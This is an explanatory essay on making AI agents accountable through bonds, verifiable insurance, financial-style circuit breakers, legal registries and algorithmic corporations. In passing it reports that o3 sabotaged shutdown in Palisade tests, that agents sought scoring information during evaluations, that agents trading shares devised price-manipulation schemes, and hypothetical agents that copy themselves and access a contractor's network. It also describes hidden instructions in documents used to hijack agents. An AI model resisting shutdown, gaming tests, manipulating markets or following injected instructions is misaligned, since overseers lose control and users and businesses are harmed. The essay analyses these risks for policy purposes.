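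Companies that drill for oil and gas on US public land must post a bond to cover cleaning up their wells. In 2019, the Government Accountability Office reported that these bonds averaged $2,122 per well, while cleanup cost about $20,000 to $145,000 per well. A company could therefore save money by abandoning a well and forfeiting its bond. The government had not raised the minimum bonds since the 1950s and 1960s. Bonds for AI agents could become too small much sooner, because an agent's owner can give it new powers in an afternoon.

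### Verifiable agent insurance

The most developed bond for AI agents comes from Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026), in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*. It lets a company that provides an agent back its promises to users with money:

1. **Promise.** The provider writes a rule that software can check, for example that an e-mail assistant will write only to addresses on a list. It also sets a payout for breaking the rule, such as 0.1 ether, a digital currency. Hashes of the rule go onto a public blockchain, so the provider can't quietly change it later.
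2. **Escrow.** The provider deposits a reserve, say one ether, with a program on the blockchain. Anyone can see how much is left.
3. **Signed trace.** Software records every tool the agent uses. It signs a hash of the record after each action and sends it to the user, and by default it posts one on the blockchain after every ten records or 30 seconds. It also announces each action beforehand, so that the provider can't carry out an action and leave it off the record.
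4. **Challenge.** A user who notices a broken promise files a claim and deposits a bond, which discourages baseless claims. The escrow program sets aside the payout.
5. **Verdict.** The provider has three days to hand the full record to an independent verifier. The verifier compares it with the hashes and runs the rule on it. If the provider sends nothing, or sends an altered record, the user wins.
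6. **Payout.** A user who wins receives the payout and gets the bond back. A user who loses forfeits the bond to the provider.

The scheme is a bond, despite its name. Nobody pays premiums, the money belongs to the provider, and the payout is a fixed sum that may be more or less than the user lost. The scheme improves on the usual contract, which caps the provider's liability at a year's fees and may leave the user to ask the provider for the evidence.

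Hua and colleagues tested the whole process with 16 challenges on a working blockchain. In two of them, the provider had deleted a forbidden action before posting any hash, and only the user who held a signed hash won. Recording each action took less than a tenth of a second, and posting the hashes cost under one cent per session.

### How many violations it detects

Hua and colleagues measured detection by writing promises based on the rules of three existing tests and checking them against the records of agents taking those tests. They then changed the record-keeping for two of the tests so that approvals, for instance, appeared as separate entries rather than within a conversation.

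| Test | Runs with a violation | Detected, ordinary records | Detected, structured records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents that attackers hijack (AgentDojo) | 427 | 399 (93%) | Not changed |
| Customer service (τ³-bench) | 274 | 49 (18%) | 164 (60%) |
| Office work (ClawsBench) | 8 | 3 (38%) | 3 (38%) |
| All | 709 | 451 (63.6%) | 566 (79.8%) |

The totals depend heavily on the hijacked agents, which supplied most of the violations and were easy to catch because they sent money or messages to the wrong place. In the customer service test, which is closer to the refund example, the system missed four in five violations until it got better records. The office test had too few violations to show much. Three AI models labeled which runs broke a rule, and in a sample of 30 office runs they found only one of the five violations that human readers found.

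The system also raised false alarms in 6.7% of runs without a violation, and in 7.4% with the structured records. In one of these runs, a user asked the agent to send hotel details to his wife and gave her address in the message. The system flagged this as a violation because her address wasn't on the approved list, and a provider would have had to pay for the mistake. If the shop checked refund claims with the same error rate, a $300 deposit would cost its honest customers about as much as their refunds were worth.

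These figures assume that the provider installs the recording software honestly and that the records are accurate. A harness like the one Dai and colleagues built, which corrupted its log as it ran, would defeat the system. Users also have to trust the verifier, although Hua and colleagues suggest that a cryptographic proof could eventually replace it.

### Facts that a log can't settle

The refund shop could hold an operator to a promise of no more than two claims a day, because the log shows how many there were. It couldn't enforce a promise that every claim is true, because the log shows that the agent reported broken headphones, not whether they were broken. Hua and colleagues restrict their system to rules that software can check, which excludes most of what the shop cares about.

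Recourse sends unclear cases to arbitration. It settles clearer ones by letting a claim stand unless somebody challenges it in time. The claimant and the challenger each put up a deposit, and the loser's goes to the winner. If both deposits are *b* and checking the claim costs *c*, a challenge pays only if the challenger's chance of winning exceeds

½ + *c*/(2*b*).

With $20 deposits and a check that costs $5, a challenger has to be at least 62.5% sure that a claim is false for a challenge to be worthwhile. If the check costs $20, a challenge isn't worthwhile even when the claim is certainly false, so small claims are likely to go unchecked. Bindschaedler and colleagues simulated claimants who inflated their losses and were never challenged, and uncompensated harm rose to about five times its usual level.

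### Provoked violations

A payout also gives people a reason to make an agent misbehave. A user could hide instructions in a document, then collect the money when the agent follows them. Hua and colleagues accept this because they think an agent should keep its promises even when someone tries to trick it. That seems reasonable for one curious user, but it is riskier when the user has agents too. If one attempt in 100 succeeds and the payout is $300, each attempt earns $3 on average. An agent that makes attempts for five cents each could empty the reserve before anyone with a real loss files a claim. The user's bond doesn't prevent this, because the user files a claim only after a trick has worked.

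A provider could also drain its own reserve by triggering a violation in sessions it controls and paying itself before its customers could claim. Hua and colleagues argue that everyone would see the empty reserve, so the provider could do this only once before ruining its reputation. This argument is weaker for a provider that can start again under a new name.

If the shop kept forfeited deposits, it might also be tempted to provoke violations, for example by wording its refund policy so that agents misread it. Limiting payouts to proven losses would remove most of these incentives, but someone would then have to assess each loss.

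### What an insurer adds

Insurance suits the honest refund company, which has a 10% chance a year of making the $200,000 error, or 4% if it runs the $4,000 test. The company owns only $50,000, so it can lose no more than that, and the error would cost it an average of $5,000 a year. The test would reduce that to $2,000, saving less than the test costs, so the company skips it.

An insurer can change that decision through the premium it charges. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) suggests calculating the premium by multiplying the cost of an incident, the number of incidents per unit of use, and the amount the client uses its agents. The insurer then adjusts the result for the type of system, the industry and the chance that many clients fail together, and divides it by one minus its profit margin. If the refund company runs the test, its expected loss is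 $8,000, so with a 20% margin and no other adjustments it would pay a premium of $10,000, compared with $25,000 without the test. An insured company would therefore spend $4,000 on the test to save $15,000 on its premium.

The company still wouldn't buy the policy voluntarily. The premium and the test would cost it $14,000 a year, while going uninsured costs it only $5,000 because the shop bears the rest. The operators who most need insurance will buy it only if a law, or a counterparty such as the shop, makes it a condition of running an agent.

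Audits let the insurer confirm that the company ran the test. Fortune (2025) described one start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which combines a safety standard, independent attempts to make agents fail, and liability cover whose price reflects the results. Trout and two co-authors work there, so they have an interest in the success of this market. As one encouraging precedent, they cite the insurers of American anaesthetists, who pooled their claims records to find out what went wrong and cut premiums by 15% to 25% for doctors who adopted safer practices. Deaths fell from 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, though medical equipment also improved in those decades, so the insurers were not responsible for the whole decline.

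The evidence from insurance against hacking is more mixed. Trout and colleagues cite a German survey in which insured firms' losses rose by about 70% over four years, while losses across the economy rose by 250%. But insurers may have chosen firms that were already safer, and scholars generally doubt that this kind of insurance reduces harm.

An insurer's interests can also conflict with accountability. It pays less if its client wins in court, and Trout and colleagues acknowledge evidence that insurers have sometimes helped clients hide damaging information. A victim might then receive money without finding out what happened.

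### Careless clients and thin data

Insurance can make people careless, because someone else pays for their mistakes. If the insurer can't tell whether the refund company tested its agent, it has to charge the same premium either way, and the company has no reason to run the test. Insurers usually respond by making the client pay part of each loss, which works less well when the client has few assets.

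Insurers also have a problem when they can't tell careful clients from careless ones. Suppose half of all refund companies run the test and half don't. The insurer has to charge them all $17,500, although the careful ones should pay $10,000. Some careful companies leave, the average risk rises, and the premium moves towards $25,000.

Insurers normally price a risk from past losses, but an insurer with 100 careful refund companies would see only about four claims a year, too few to tell whether the true risk is 3% or 6%. After five years it would have enough claims, but by then the companies would be using very different agents. Recent trends are also mixed. Trout and colleagues estimate that incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% between 2023 and 2025, though they consider the data too noisy for strong conclusions. But the worst incidents have become more serious, from an invented refund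 policy in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025.

Insurers can partly replace data on past losses with tests of the agent itself. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends measuring how often an agent fails at realistic tasks, then attacking it to find out how badly it can fail. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) proposes estimating losses from an agent's observable behaviour and the customer's exposure. Both methods assume that agents behave in use as they did when measured. Most of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have been looking for information about how their test was scored, so an insurer shouldn't accept a good score without further checks.

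### One model failing everywhere

An insurer can promise more than it holds because its clients rarely all have losses in the same year. With 1,000 careful refund companies, it collects $10 million in premiums and expects to pay for 40 errors, or $8 million. If the errors are independent, claims will almost never exceed $12 million. But if 300 of the companies use the same model, and an update makes it misread refund policies, the insurer owes $60 million, or six years of premiums.

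Anthropic, Google and OpenAI already supply the models behind more than 80% of business use, according to Trout and colleagues. In 2025, OpenAI made one of its models more flattering and withdrew the change about a week later, after many people complained. A flaw in refund claims could spread just as widely, and at one claim every ten seconds, each agent would reach about 60,000 claims in a week. Companies can reduce the risk by keeping a second provider's model ready, but that helps only if they notice the fault.

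Deposits have the same weakness. In a simulation by Bindschaedler and colleagues, a bond set at ten times the largest single payout covered eight simultaneous failures but ran short at 16. A bond large enough for every failure would bring back the $3 million problem, with most of the money idle most of the time.

Insurers currently protect themselves by setting low limits and excluding failures of the underlying model. The refund company would then have no cover for model failures, which it can do least about. It would also have to show where the fault lay, but Trout and colleagues note that a model's mistake is often impossible to distinguish from a bad setting without proper logs.

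### Cover on the market in 2026

As of March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents came from older policies that don't mention AI, according to Trout and colleagues. The industry calls this unintended coverage "silent" cover. The insurer hasn't charged for the risk, and the client finds out whether the policy applies only after a loss. A think-tank report warned that the wording of such policies could lead to disputes, as Rosanes (2026) reported in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*.

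Insurers are now removing this cover. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI to general liability policies. One version excludes injury, property damage and harms such as defamation, and narrower versions exclude only some of these (Insurance Journal, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026). These exclusions would make little difference to the refund company, because general liability policies rarely pay for purely financial losses. The insurer W. R. Berkley has written a broader exclusion for professional liability and directors' policies that applies to almost any use of AI, and this should concern the company more.

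In July, nobody knew how many insurers were using the standard AI exclusions. Lucas (2026) says in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* that by November the exclusions were spreading through both general and professional policies, and most clients hadn't checked theirs. Interviewed for Hinton's (2026) *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*, Erin Kenneally agrees that insurers are excluding AI faster than they are adding cover for it. Her company sells evidence to insurers that want to price AI, so she benefits if others see a gap in cover.

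Some firms sell cover written for AI:

- The start-up Armilla developed the first chatbot policies at Lloyd's, the London insurance market. They pay legal costs and compensation, but only if the chatbot performs far worse than expected, as The Decoder's *Lloyd’s insurers launch first AI chatbot error policies* reports. An agent that makes its usual number of mistakes wouldn't qualify.
- Armilla has since raised its limit to $25 million per organisation and extended its cover for autonomous agents, according to FFNews' *Armilla AI Raises Lloyd’s-Backed Coverage to $25M* (2026). The highest limits that Trout and colleagues found were $50 million.
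- The insurer Chaucer covers hacking and technical breakdowns in one policy, while Armilla covers the behaviour of the AI in another, as Reinsurance News describes. This leaves less room for argument about which policy applies.
- Harbor, a start-up that raised $10 million in October, wants to monitor a company's agents, block dangerous actions and cover the remaining risk with its own money, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026).

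A $25 million limit is 125 times the cost of the refund company's error, so the obstacles to insuring ordinary mistakes are a policy's price and wording, not its limit. None of these announcements includes the number of policies sold or claims paid.

The attack on Hugging Face exposed another gap in policy wording. Insurers have spent years defining what counts as a hack, as Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) notes, but they wrote those definitions with human attackers in mind. In August, insurers including MSIG, QBE and Beazley were considering whether a rogue agent fits their description of a cyber criminal, according to Cyber Daily's *Cyber insurers change policies to cover rogue AI agents* (2026). If it doesn't, a victim insured against hacking could receive nothing.

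### Harms too large to cover

A bond can pay out only the amount deposited, but some harms have no limit. Recourse doesn't cover leaked data, irreversible payments or damage to a reputation, because nobody can cap these losses in advance or undo them afterwards. Its designers would instead require a person to approve actions that risk these losses, which would slow the agent down.

Insurance reaches further, but not far enough for disasters. If a developer with $1 billion causes $10 billion of damage, a $50 million policy pays half a percent of it. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer some cover for AI disasters below $50 billion and almost none above that. They suggest several additions:

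- Developers could insure one another. American nuclear operators have a shared insurer of this kind, alongside a body that inspects their plants, and serious incidents became much rarer after the accident at Three Mile Island. Each operator has a reason to care about its neighbours' safety because it helps to pay for their accidents.
- Investors could buy catastrophe bonds, which pay interest but lose their value if a specified disaster happens.
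- Governments could cover losses above a certain size, as the United States did for terrorism after insurers withdrew in 2001 and large building projects stopped.

A government guarantee can also make developers careless, since taxpayers bear the worst losses. The guarantee would need the same inspections and risk-based prices as private insurance, and a government may find it harder than an insurer to refuse coverage to a politically important company.

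### People without capital

A $300 deposit is a minor inconvenience to someone with savings, but it stops someone with $50 from claiming a $20 refund. A surety would mainly serve businesses, because checking one customer would cost it more than the refund is worth. It would probably still want security from a refund company that owns $50,000 and needs $3 million of bonds.

*The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) proposes that agents without assets could pledge their reputation instead. Each completed job would add to a public score, which the agent would lose if it defaulted. This could help an agent with a long record and no money, but not a new agent, which has no record to pledge. Losing the score also wouldn't repay the victim of a default or deter a cheat who plans to disappear. The paper doesn't test the idea.

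The shop could instead combine deposits with a quota. Each verified person could have one claim open without a deposit and would deposit $300 for every further claim until the shop had reviewed the first. Most honest customers would never need to pay a deposit, because they rarely have two broken purchases at once. An operator who wanted 10,000 claims open would need almost $3 million or 10,000 rented identities, each worth at most $19.95 to him. A carer who handles refunds for twenty elderly people could avoid the deposits if each client signed a delegation token, because each claim would then count against that client's allowance.

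## Stopping harm that spreads in minutes

A deposit or an insurance policy settles who pays for harm, but a fast agent can do more harm than either covers before anyone notices. The amount at risk is

exposure = actions per second × loss per action × seconds until someone stops the agent.

Suppose the fraudulent operator runs 100 copies of his refund agent, and each copy files a $20 claim every ten seconds. Together they file ten claims a second and cost the shop $200 a second. They finish all 10,000 claims in about 17 minutes, so staff who review refunds two days later will find the whole $200,000 gone. To keep the loss to $1,000, the shop would have to stop the copies within five seconds, which is too fast for a person.

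Share trading had this problem long before AI agents existed. The SEC, the American securities regulator, gives an example in its 2010 rule *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access*. A faulty program sends 1,000 orders a second, averaging 300 shares at $20 each. If nobody notices for two minutes, it places 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

### The flash crash of 2010

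On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell 5% to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Can Turtles Fly's *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reproduces the official report's summary, which describes how a mutual fund company sold 75,000 futures contracts on an index of large American companies, worth about $4.1 billion. The company used a program that sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. An earlier sale of that size had taken the company more than five hours, but this one took 20 minutes.

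High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and then traded them back and forth. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. This raised trading volume, so the program sold faster even though few real buyers were left. Chilton's *Crash Cart* (2010), a statement by a commissioner at the futures regulator, says there was no single culprit, since bad economic news from Europe had unsettled the markets all day.

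At 2:45 p.m., the futures exchange's software automatically paused trading in the contracts for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and soon began to rise. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, credits the pause with giving traders time to enter, change or cancel orders. It has an interest in praising its own software, but the timing supports its account. The price had dropped 1.7% in the 15 seconds before the pause. The recovery also didn't depend on the mutual fund's program stopping, because the program kept selling for about six minutes after the pause.

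Automatic pauses did damage elsewhere, however. Many firms that normally stood ready to buy shares had set their own software to stop trading if prices moved too far. Each pause protected the firm that used it, but together they left some shares with hardly any buyers. A few shares sold for a penny. After the market closed, the exchanges agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades made between 2:40 and 3 p.m. at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40.

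### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker halts trading when prices move by a set amount. American markets already had one in 2010, but the SEC's chair, Schapiro (2010), told Congress that the Dow Jones index's 9.16% fall was too small to trigger it. The SEC soon approved pauses for individual shares. In September 2010, it extended them to about a thousand large companies and clarified when exchanges should cancel mistaken trades (SEC, 2010).

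In May 2012 it approved a more precise replacement (Federal Register, 2012). Exchanges may trade a share only within a band around its average price over the previous five minutes. For most large companies, the band was initially 5% either way. The band blocks a single order at an absurd price but lets trading near the normal price continue. Trading pauses only if the price really has to move outside the band.

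Price bands can't supply buyers when there are too few. On 24 August 2015, share prices again fell sharply when the market opened. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, which summarises the SEC's study of that day, reports that for the largest companies, the volume of orders near the current price was more than 70% lower than usual.

The market-wide circuit breaker's new settings had their first real test in March 2020, when fear of COVID-19 triggered it four times. Each time, the main share index had fallen 7% from the previous day's close, and trading stopped for 15 minutes. *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) concludes that the halts seem to have calmed the market without causing harm. Price swings became smaller after trading resumed, but the exchanges that wrote the report also run the circuit breaker, and nobody can know how those days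 would have gone without it. On three of the four days, the index closed below the level that had triggered the halt, but that isn't a failure, because the bad news was real and a halt is only meant to give people time to take it in.

### Knight Capital and checks before each order

Before the SEC adopted its market access rule (Rule 15c3-5) in 2010, some brokers let customers send orders directly to an exchange under the broker's identifier. The broker was legally responsible for these orders but might not see them until after they had gone through. The rule requires the broker's software to check every order before it goes out and block any that look mistaken or would take the customer or the firm over a preset financial limit. The broker must control the checks itself, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply with the rule.

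The rule had been in force for about a year when the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains how. During an update, a technician missed one of eight servers, leaving behind code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. A later change had disabled the part of this code that stopped it once it had bought or sold enough shares. When 212 customer orders reached the server, it kept sending new orders to the market and made more than four million trades.

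Knight had several chances to stop this. Before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 e-mails that named the old code, but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. Senior staff then saw large positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to the software that sent the orders. By the end, Knight held about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions. If they grew at a steady pace, they would have passed $2 million within the first second. While trying to fix the fault, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working, and those servers began to fail in the same way.

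Knight had no automatic checks at the point where the orders left the firm, so the case offers little evidence of how well such checks work. It does show how little a legal duty can achieve without them. Knight's compliance review had concluded that the firm met the rule, and its chief executive had signed a certificate believing it did.

FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulator, was still finding compliance problems about a decade after the rule. Its *Market Access* findings from that time list firms that had no limits on orders before they went out. *Market Access Rule*, FINRA's findings from the following year, adds firms that relied on suppliers' controls without understanding how they worked. An operator who trusts an agent provider's default settings could easily make the same mistake. These findings don't show how many bad orders the checks have blocked, so the best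 argument for the rule is still that checking each order before it goes out stops a bad one before it causes a loss.

Regulators also wanted better records. *The Telltale Trade* (Daly, 2010) named a proposed consolidated audit trail, a record of orders across the whole market, as one of the two main responses to the flash crash, alongside circuit breakers. According to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, regulators published their final findings on 30 September, almost five months after a crash that was over in less than an hour. An audit trail could shorten that delay and help identify who was responsible, but it can't stop a fault while it is happening.

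### What the shop can borrow

The shop can adapt several of these measures. Suppose it normally pays $2,000 in refunds a day and its staff recognise the operator's pattern after two days.

| Measure | Loss to the operator's agents | Effect on honest customers |
|---|---|---|
| None | $200,000 | None |
| Pay no more than $6,000 a day without review | $12,000 | Some wait for staff |
| Hold every refund for three days | $0 | All wait three days |
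| Suspend anyone who files 100 claims within a minute | $2,000 | Some refund companies lose access |

Each measure has a weakness. An attacker can use up the $6,000 daily cap in 30 seconds, which blocks everyone's refunds. The suspension rule works only if the shop can tell that the 100 copies belong to one operator. Even then, he could file 99 claims a minute and finish in 101 minutes instead of 17.

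Holding refunds works best here because it gives staff time to find the fraud before any money leaves. If the hold lasts longer than detection takes, the agent's speed no longer matters. Delaying a $20 refund does little harm, but delaying an urgent payment can do a lot. Delay also can't help with harm that is complete as soon as it happens, such as a data leak.

Operators can also set limits to protect themselves from their agents' mistakes. A spending cap should cover all copies together, since 100 copies with a $500 limit each can spend $50,000. The market access rule similarly requires a limit on each customer's total. Unmitigated Risk's *AI Agent Security*, a blog post that uses Knight as a warning, recommends narrow permissions that expire automatically. Expiry stops a forgotten agent even if nobody notices the fault and revokes its credential. But an agent filing ten claims a second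 could still file 3,000 mistaken claims worth $60,000 under a five-minute permission, so it needs a cap as well.

Reversing transactions is harder outside a stock exchange. The exchanges could cancel trades because they kept the official record of both sides. The shop might reverse a refund to a payment card, but if the operator has already moved the money, someone else has to bear the loss. Even where cancellation works, the prospect of it can disrupt trading. During the flash crash, some firms stopped trading partly because they feared that exchanges would cancel one half of a deal and leave them with the other. Clear rules for cancelling trades, announced beforehand, reduce that fear.

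Knight's failed repair also suggests that when an agent behaves strangely, staff should first stop it, using a method they have already tested, and only then look for the cause. Some companies are automating the first step. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) mentions a system that NVIDIA launched in September 2026, which confines each agent to a sealed environment. If an agent tries to get out, the system can isolate it using hardware that the agent doesn't run on.

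### What markets have and agents lack

Share orders reach an exchange through a limited number of licensed brokers, so one rule for brokers covers almost all orders, but AI agents can reach a shop from any computer. IT Brew's *The flash crash of 2010 offers warning as AI automates* (2025) discusses a retailer whose agents search a marketplace of suppliers and order a year's stock at once, pushing up prices. Ordinary marketplaces have no circuit breaker to interrupt such buying.

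Exchanges also share a clock and a stock index that triggers trading halts. In March 2020, software checked the index every second, and a 7% fall halted trading in more than 9,000 securities. Shops have no common index of refund claims, so if the operator files one claim at each of 10,000 shops, each shop sees a normal number of claims.

A single regulator can make stock exchanges act together, but futures have a separate regulator. In March 2020, the futures exchange learned of each stock market halt on a conference call and manually halted its own trading about a minute later. Traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts in those gaps. An agent might deal with a shop in one country through a provider in another and a bank in a third, with no shared regulator and no such call to coordinate a stop.

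The nearest equivalent to a broker is probably a payment network, because most refunds pass through one and it can add up claims across shops. But no payment network could have detected the attack on Hugging Face, which involved stolen credentials rather than payments. Model providers could also stop many agents at once, but operators can avoid them by running open models on their own computers.

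In 2010, the futures exchange's software stopped trading at once and needed to pause it for only five seconds. Better Markets, an advocacy group for stricter financial regulation, is therefore only partly right to argue that circuit breakers work over minutes or longer and may come too late for agents that act in milliseconds. Its example of a bank run is more worrying. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew about $42 billion in a day. If agents managed companies' cash and used similar models, they might all withdraw it within seconds. Each withdrawal would be lawful and within its limit, so checks on individual transactions wouldn't prevent the run. Only a halt across the whole bank would, and the bank would have to decide beforehand when to call one.

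### Automatic penalties

A program can also impose a penalty as fast as the agent acts, for example by closing an account or paying out a deposit from escrow. This keeps the operator from moving their money first, but the program's mistakes take effect just as quickly.

Suppose a payment network checks a million honest users and wrongly suspends 1% of them, or 10,000 people. If it repeats the check every month and its errors are independent, about 114,000 honest users will lose access at least once within a year. If there are also 1,000 cheats and the check catches 90% of them, a single check suspends 900 cheats along with the 10,000 honest users, so 92% of those suspended are honest.

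The kind of penalty makes a large difference. If the network only holds a $20 refund for two days, most of the 10,000 will barely notice. If it takes a $300 deposit from each of them, together they lose $3 million. So it makes sense to let software pause a transaction but require a person to approve anything permanent. But even a pause can be serious for someone whose agent pays the rent or a business whose agents handle all its orders.

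If a fair review of each appeal takes half an hour, the 10,000 cases will take 5,000 hours. Finishing them within two days would require about 313 people working eight hours a day. The reviewers also need the power to restore accounts and return money. Cheats can have their agents appeal too, with almost no effort, which pushes honest users further back in the queue.

Users need to know what they are accused of before they can respond. Better Markets wants people to receive a specific reason when an automated system turns them down. The network could show a user the transactions that led to the suspension but keep its exact threshold secret, so that cheats don't learn how to stay below it.

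A low number of appeals doesn't prove a system is accurate. Families have sued the American insurer UnitedHealth, alleging that it used an AI model to deny care to elderly patients, knowing the model was wrong 90% of the time. According to the complaint, the company relied on patients lacking the knowledge or resources to appeal. A court has let the case proceed. If the allegations are true, the right to appeal protected very few of the people who needed it.

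### Legal checks inside each transaction

Blycha and colleagues want to check whether an act is lawful at the moment an agent performs it. In November 2026 they proposed the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), which would connect each agent to a legal person and to rules that software can apply. For the refund company's agent, it might work like this:

1. The company enters the agent in an independent registry, which names the company as the responsible party.
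2. It attaches a "smart legal instrument", a legal document that software can also read. This might allow the agent to claim up to $50 for each broken item, subject to the consumer law in force at the time.
3. When the agent prepares a claim, software compares it with the instrument. A $60 claim breaks the limit, so the software blocks it.
4. If the agent keeps breaking its limits, the company can cancel its authority altogether, using what Blycha and colleagues call a "legal kill switch".

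Like the market access rule, the proposal requires a check before an action and a party responsible for it. The registry would also give agents licensed points of entry, similar to those of stock markets. Blycha and colleagues argue that a responsible director couldn't approve an agent without a way to limit and revoke its authority, because published incidents have made the danger foreseeable. If courts agreed, companies would have a reason to adopt such controls even without a new law.

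AULA's first demanding assumption is that lawyers can write rules precisely enough for software to apply them as fast as agents act. The market access rule mostly relies on numbers, such as an order's price and size. A $50 limit is equally easy to check, but consumer law often depends on what is reasonable, and people can disagree about that for months. The software also couldn't verify whether the goods in a claim were broken, a limitation it shares with the bonds that rely on logs.

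Blycha and colleagues also believe that existing legal processes can't cope with agents, and that any economy that includes agents needs some infrastructure of this kind to keep functioning. That claim is much stronger than the evidence supports. They cite Robodebt, an Australian scheme that automatically demanded money from welfare recipients, as proof that automated decisions can cause widespread harm without adequate legal control. But the government itself ran Robodebt, so nobody needed a registry to find out who was responsible. Blycha and colleagues list empirical testing and a formal account of possible attacks among the open questions.

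The registry would have little effect if shops kept dealing with unregistered agents. A shop that refused them would lose honest customers to its competitors, so few shops would want to be the first to refuse. Blycha and colleagues therefore consider making registration a condition of taking part in the economy. Governments would have to enforce that condition across borders, or the fraudulent operator could send his agents to shops in countries without it.

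## Holding the agent itself to account

A registry that links every agent to a responsible party is of little use if no court can reach that party. The fraudulent operator may hide his name, spend the refunds or live in a country that ignores the judgment. If the honest refund company tested its agent carefully, it did nothing wrong and may owe nothing. Courts can still reach the agent itself, along with its account, its computing power and its permission to deal with others. Some scholars therefore want courts to penalise the agent directly, much as they fine a company rather than its staff.

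An agent would need some form of legal personhood, meaning the capacity to hold rights and duties, to be sued in its own name. Blycha and colleagues note that no AI system has it yet. In 2017, the European Parliament suggested creating "electronic persons" that could be held liable. An EU expert group advised against the idea two years later, according to *Operational Agency* (2026), and *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) reports that the EU has since withdrawn the proposal.

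### Which person, and which agent?

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) makes the most detailed case for penalising agents. It describes a hypothetical person who lets an AI assistant speed up their home internet connection. The assistant starts 17 copies of itself and consults agents from other companies. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the household has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can tell which agent chose to use that network.

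Thin identity links an act to the person behind it, which is also the purpose of identity binding. Thick identity links the act to the agent that performed it, where "agent" means a lasting group of AI processes that pursue the same goals. The 17 copies might count as one agent or as 17, depending on whether they pursue the same goals. Arbel and colleagues think courts need both kinds of identity, and their argument has four premises.

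Arbel and colleagues begin by claiming that people can't monitor everything their agents do. A shop chain can't foresee that an employee will commit murder, so the law punishes the employee as well as any manager who was at fault. Agents can also act in ways nobody asked for. In one study they cite, agents trained to trade shares developed schemes to drive up a price and then sell.

But people can limit an agent without watching it. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2025) describes an imaginary agent that tries to buy a book for $24 million, a price that competing pricing programs actually produced in 2011. The card company declines the payment because it exceeds the customer's credit limit. Such limits work well against obvious mistakes, but a false $20 refund claim would fall under any reasonable spending cap. The premise is therefore strongest for harm that looks like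 ordinary business.

The next premise is that capable agents respond to incentives, which doesn't require them to feel fear or pain. An agent that meets an obstacle looks for another route, so a fine that makes one route expensive should push it towards another. Arbel and colleagues offer an online simulation in which readers can change the penalties and see how language models react. They also cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when the prompt said that the computer held their only copy.

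Those tests suggest that stated consequences can influence a model, but also show that the influence is unstable. The o3 model resisted less when researchers merely replaced "allow yourself to be shut down" with "allow the machine to be shut down". In the simulated society of *Guardrails Between Agents*, sanctions didn't deter the agent that received most of them. None of these experiments involved fining an agent that owned real money.

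Penalties deter an agent that responds to them only if that agent receives them. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this third premise with identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna gets the blame whenever Betty misbehaves, and Betty doesn't care about Anna, no punishment will deter Betty. If instead both twins are satisfied as long as either gets what she wants, Anna will gladly confess to Betty's offences, so a court has to punish both. The right target depends on whose goals the punishment frustrates, which an outsider can't determine by counting the copies or models involved.

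The last premise is that penalties can target resources. Whatever its goal, an agent needs computing power to run and usually money to act. If each group of agents has its own pool of resources, a court can penalise the group by taking from the pool, without knowing how many agents share it or what they are trying to achieve.

### The algorithmic corporation

Arbel and colleagues propose a new legal entity to hold the pool. An algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, would have human owners but AI managers. It could own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. For the refund agent, it might work like this:

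1. The owner of the refund company registers an A-corp and puts $50,000 into it. The registry records her name, which the shop doesn't need to see in an ordinary transaction.
2. The registry gives the A-corp a number and publishes its public key. An AI manager holds the matching private key, which works as the A-corp's signing certificate.
3. The manager issues narrower permissions to other AIs. One may only read refund policies, while another may file claims of up to $50 until Friday.
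4. The shop checks the signature and the permission against the registry before it accepts a claim. Arbel and colleagues expect this to take less than a third of a second.
5. If the claims turn out to be wrong, the shop can sue the A-corp and collect from its $50,000. Any act with a valid signature counts as the A-corp's own, so it can't argue that a sub-agent exceeded its instructions.

Most of the technology already exists. Browsers check websites' certificates in a similar way, and Wyoming and Tennessee recognise organisations governed by software. The registry provides thin identity because every A-corp has a named owner.

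Thick identity is supposed to emerge from the managers' incentives. If a manager gives the key to an AI with different goals, that AI may spend the A-corp's money on those goals or do something that gets the A-corp sued. An AI trying to book a flight to Istanbul therefore has reason to give only narrow permissions to one trying to book a flight to Copenhagen. A-corps whose managers choose badly will run out of money. Those that survive should behave like single agents with consistent goals, even though nobody has inspected the AIs that run them.

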